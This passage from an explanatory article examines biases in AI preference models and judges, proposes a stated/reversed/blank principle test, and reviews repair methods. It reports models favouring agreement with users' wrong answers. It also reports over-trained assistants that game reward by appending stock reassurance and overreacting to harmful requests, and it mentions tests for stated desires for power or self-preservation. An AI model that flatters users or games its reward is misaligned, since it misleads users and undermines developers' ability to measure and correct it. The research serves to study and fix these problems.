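- an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words
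- a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words

A preference model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. None of the five models did. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected for length bias.

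The study also reports position bias in all five models. Each model reads a single response, so "position" here means where the correct answer appears among options listed in the text. In one test, a question listed four options and the researchers moved the correct one between A and D. In the other, the options appeared as running text separated by commas, with the correct one first or last. The models' preferences varied by 2 to 28% across positions. This bias is unrelated to the order in which a judge reads two responses, so swapping that order would not fix it.

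Two other findings are relevant to what a judge might pass on. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also rose or fell slightly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those language models. A fixed order could produce this kind of preference, but the study didn't trace its source.

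### The three-principle test

In all of these experiments, researchers tested for a bias they had named in advance. A developer can instead change the principle and measure how much of the score changes with it. The test has five steps.

1. Choose several thousand pairs, and keep some aside for testing.
2. Label every pair under the stated principle, such as "choose the less harmful response", under its reverse, "choose the more harmful response", and with the principle left blank.
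3. Repeat the labelling in several formats, for instance with different option names and with the responses converted to plain text, always in both orders.
4. Train a preference model on each set of labels, with the same starting model and settings.
5. Score the test pairs with every preference model and compare the gaps.

Testing 5,000 pairs with three principles, four formats and two orders takes 120,000 queries, which cost less than $1,200 in total at under a cent each. The preference models can be small. The blank version should also omit any worked examples that show the judge which kind of response to choose, because those examples imply a principle. A commercial judge may refuse to answer the reversed question, so the program should record refusals separately.

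Take one pair in which response X is less harmful than Y. Under the stated principle, X leads by 1.2 logits, a label of 0.77. Under the reversed principle, a fully obedient judge with no other preferences would give −1.2. This judge gives −0.2, a label of 0.45. If P is the part of the lead that follows the principle and N is the part that doesn't,

P + N = 1.2 and −P + N = −0.2

so P = (1.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.7 and N = (1.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. Of X's lead, 0.7 follows the principle and 0.5 stays the same whichever way the principle points.

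The 0.5 includes more than a format effect. X may also be clearer or more accurate than Y, and a judge tends to notice that even when the principle is about something else. Most chat models have also been trained to prefer harmless responses, and a judge will keep some of that preference when the query asks for the opposite. Length and formatting account for the rest, along with any position or label effect that the two orders did not cancel.

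The calculation also assumes that the judge follows both principles equally strongly. If it follows the reversed one only half as strongly, the second equation becomes −0.5P + N = −0.2. This gives P = 0.93 and N = 0.27, so the simple calculation understates the judge's obedience. The blank query, which states no principle, helps distinguish these cases. X should lead by about 0.5 if the judge follows both principles equally, and by about 0.27 if it follows the reversed one half as strongly. A blank result close to 1.2 would mean that the judge chooses the less harmful response by default, so stating the principle adds little.

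Comparing formats divides N further. If converting both responses to plain text and equal length lowers N from 0.5 to 0.2, length and formatting accounted for about 0.3 of it, provided the rewriting kept the content. The remaining 0.2 is the judge's general opinion of the two responses, and the developer has to decide whether they want it.

P and N vary from pair to pair, so the overall result should come from all the test pairs together. Call the two responses X and Y at random, and let ρ be the correlation between the gaps under the stated and reversed principles. If P and N are unrelated across pairs, the principle's share of the variation in scores is

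(1 − ρ) / 2

A correlation (ρ) of −1 means that the principle decides everything, and +1 means that it makes no difference. At ρ = 0.2, the principle's share is 40%. Training noise pulls ρ towards zero and the share towards 50%, which would overstate the principle's influence on a judge that mostly ignores it. Training two preference models on each set of labels, with different random seeds, shows how much noise there is.

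The comparison can be made on the labels alone, without training a preference model, but the results may differ from those based on scores. Showing the responses in a fixed order adds to N in the labels, but the effect remains in the scores only if the preference model can recognise the source of each response. A bias that appears in a few hundred pairs may hardly show in the labels but affect the scores of every formatted response.

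### How far do judges obey?

The closest thing to a reversed principle comes from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Their method takes a set of preference labels and derives a short list of principles that would explain them. To test whether a judge could follow principles that contradicted its usual judgments, they took human preferences between chatbot answers, flipped every label, and derived principles from the flipped data. GPT-4o then judged new pairs under those principles.

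GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels 27% of the time when an ordinary prompt asked for the better answer, and 66% of the time when it was given the derived principles. If it had followed the new principles as closely as it follows its own preferences, agreement would have risen from 27% to about 73%, so the principles produced roughly 85% of that increase. On a larger sample, agreement rose from 34% to 61%, a similar proportion. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

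This is encouraging for strong judges, but the principles came from the data and may have concerned style as well as substance. With the original labels, some of the derived lists included instructions to prefer verbose answers. If the flipped lists included instructions to prefer brevity, GPT-4o's preference for length would have reversed too, and the result would overstate how well a principle about harm can override that preference. Findeis and colleagues also didn't train a preference model on the new labels.

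Evidence from a weaker judge, by contrast, suggests that the principle can have little effect on the labels. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B judge 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average. The best-matching principles included one about close caregiving (62.5%) and one about putting loved ones first (62.2%). Few of the conversations were probably about either, so the judge was presumably relying on its general sense of a good answer. On conversations where people had chosen the more helpful response, the judge matched 65.6% of their choices under a principle about cultural respect and 68.5% when asked simply for the better answer.

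An irrelevant principle of this kind would be a useful fourth condition in the test, because a judge may label a pair differently when the query contains a principle that can't decide it than when the query contains no principle at all.

The wording of a principle can nevertheless make a large difference. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained an assistant on labels made under 58 principles from Anthropic, using a method that needs no separate preference model. For each principle, Llama 3 8B compared the assistant's responses to 300 prompts with those the assistant gave before this training. The trained assistant won 62.7% of comparisons under a principle against aggression but 23.3% under one about ethical sensitivity. Llama compared the same responses under each principle, and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so most of that difference must come from the principles.

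Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained assistant won only 45.5% of the time. It did better than the original model on tests of resistance to misuse, so the training hadn't failed entirely. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models find specific prohibitions easier to follow than broad positive ideals. Style may also have affected the results. If the original model's responses were longer or better formatted, for instance, a judge that favors such responses would have marked the trained assistant down under every principle.

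Anthropic's own experiment comes closest to this test in its use of preference models. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote questions designed to draw out five traits in an assistant, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. A pretrained judge labelled pairs of responses twice, once using principles written for each trait and once using general principles about what is best for humanity. The questions and responses were the same both times, so any difference between the resulting preference models had to come from the principles.

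The differences were mostly small on nine tests of whether a preference model scores harmless answers above risky ones. The model trained with general principles did nearly as well as the one trained with specific principles on several traits, and somewhat worse overall. It did much worse on the test of an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues point out that this trait has little obvious connection with what is good for humanity. On broader tests of harmlessness, the model trained with general principles did better.

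The similarity has two possible explanations. The judge may have applied the general principle correctly, treating a desire for power as bad for humanity. Or it may have been inclined to rate such responses low regardless of the principle, in which case either set of principles would have produced much the same labels. A preference model trained with a blank principle would have distinguished the two explanations. The result for self-identity suggests that the principles had some effect, since the two sets' instructions differ most on that trait.

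The general principles seemed to work only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, and performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion. The same judge produced the labels for every model, so the smaller preference models failed to learn something that was in the labels. A weak result in the three-principle test could therefore come from the preference model rather than the labels, and comparing the labels with the model's scores would show this.

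None of these three studies measured how much of a preference model's scores comes from the principle overall. They compared principles with one another or with people's choices, but did not train preference models with the same principle stated, left blank and reversed. Their results also differ too much to suggest a single figure. GPT-4o largely followed principles that conflicted with its own preferences, while GPT-3.5-Turbo apparently could not.

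### Over-training and stock phrases

Even a preference model whose scores depend mostly on the principle can produce a strange assistant if reinforcement learning continues for too long. Bai and colleagues found that their over-trained assistants reacted too harshly to harmful requests or added reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one of these assistants correctly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

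This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Suppose the preference model gives a kind phrase an extra 0.3 points. That could be right in a reply to someone in distress, but if the phrase earns 0.3 points in every reply, the assistant can raise any reply's score by adding a few words.

It isn't clear whether such a phrase reflects a distortion or a principle followed too far. One of the principles in that work favored the response of a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person", and a judge could reasonably connect reassurance with friendliness. A developer can test this by adding the phrase to a few hundred ordinary responses and scoring them with the preference models from the three-principle test. If the phrase gains 0.3 points under the stated principle and loses 0.3 under the reversed one, the principle explains the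 gain. If it gains 0.3 under both, the judge favors the phrase regardless of the principle.

If the credit comes from the principle, the developer can rewrite the principle. Bai and colleagues changed some of their principles to discourage accusatory or overreacting responses, and the assistant's behaviour seemed to improve, though the evidence is only qualitative. If the credit doesn't come from the principle, new wording is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to repair the preference model.

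A rising reward late in training is poor evidence that the assistant is still improving, because preference models are less well calibrated at high scores. Human comparisons of samples from several stages of training are more informative, as are counts of how often the same phrases recur.

### Repairing a preference model

Zhang and colleagues nearly eliminated the preference for formatting by deleting every pair that contained bold or lists, but this removed 57% of their data, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They had more success with a preference model that gives separate scores for quality and format. Training penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, and accuracy on the same chat comparisons rose slightly to 72.8%.

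A correlation captures only roughly linear relationships. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises any statistical dependence. A second network learns to predict a feature, such as which response is longer, from the preference model's internal activations, and the preference model is trained to make that prediction harder. The method can handle features without a simple numerical measure, including flattery. Like other length corrections, it could do harm where longer responses really are better.

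Another approach is to add training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and trained preference models on the result, which gave them many examples in which the vague or jargon-filled response lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery. The models hadn't favoured those two features more than people did, so the extra examples made them favour the features too little.

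Some repairs work on a finished preference model. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over wordy correct answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction that represents length. If h is the activation for a new response and p is that direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired activation is

h − (p · h) × p

This removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark not used to find the direction. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the models' penalty on answers that express uncertainty. It failed on agreement with the user, because the direction that represents agreeing with a wrong suggestion also raises the score for agreeing with a correct one.

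In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for individual neurons whose activity varies with length, bold text or one of three other features. They then set those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values.

The most recent of these repairs changes the weight of each training pair. Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied it to a preference model based on Gemma 2 9B in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). They first trained the model normally, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the loss on a training pair tends to rise and fall with the loss on a benchmark across these versions, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark result. They used these relationships to calculate a weight for every pair, then trained the model again with those weights.

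The benchmark was RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short plain text to long formatted text. The more elaborate style belongs to the correct answer in Easy pairs and to the incorrect answer in Hard pairs. A preference model that ignored style would do equally well on both, so the gap between a model's Easy and Hard results measures its bias. The next table compares reweighting with the neuron method and with two length corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates how score changes with length and subtracts that trend.

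| Preference model | Repair | Easy | Hard | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 42.4% | 45 | 66.9% |
| | Reweighting, 3 targets | 73.6% | 56.6% | 17 | 66.4% |
| | Reweighting, 15 targets | 82.0% | 52.6% | 29 | 68.6% |
| GRM 2B | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 41 | 68.0% |
| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 33 | 68.9% |
| | Length trend | 69.5% | 67.0% | 3 | 68.9% |
| | Fixed neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 39 | 68.6% |
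| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 39 | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 23 | 73.0% |
| | Length trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20 | 71.3% |
| | Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 40 | 71.2% |

On the Easy pairs, the biased model chooses the right answer partly because of its style, so accuracy there should fall when the bias is removed. Shinoda and colleagues instead treat such a fall as a drawback and count avoiding it in their method's favour. Judged by the expected fall, fixing the neurons hardly repaired either model. Correcting for the length trend worked almost perfectly on GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which ended up preferring the plainer answer.

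The effect on a trained assistant doesn't follow directly from these figures. Shinoda and colleagues used the repaired models to label data for Llama 3 8B and compared the resulting assistants with GPT-4 Turbo. With GRM, the length penalty made the assistant's responses 28% shorter and lowered its win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Fixing the neurons raised both rates, to 50.1% and 41.9%, with almost no change in length. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and its own bias toward longer responses makes the uncorrected rates harder to interpret.

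Reweighting assigns weights to particular pairs, which lets a developer inspect what it changed. The version with three targets, one for each difficulty level, sharply reduced accuracy on safety prompts that the assistant should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing the reweighting's effect on them. The version with fifteen targets sets them separately for each subject area. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly on a Llama model.

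Because the weights are designed for RM-Bench, a separate benchmark is a fairer check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with fifteen, even though the fifteen-target version looks better on RM-Bench.

A developer who has run the three-principle test can also use it to check a repair. The developer applies the same repair to the preference models for the stated and reversed principles, then recalculates P and N. In the worked pair, a good repair would leave P at 0.7 and lower N from 0.5 towards 0.2, the part that didn't come from length or formatting. If P falls to 0.4, the repair has removed some of the principle's effect along with the bias.
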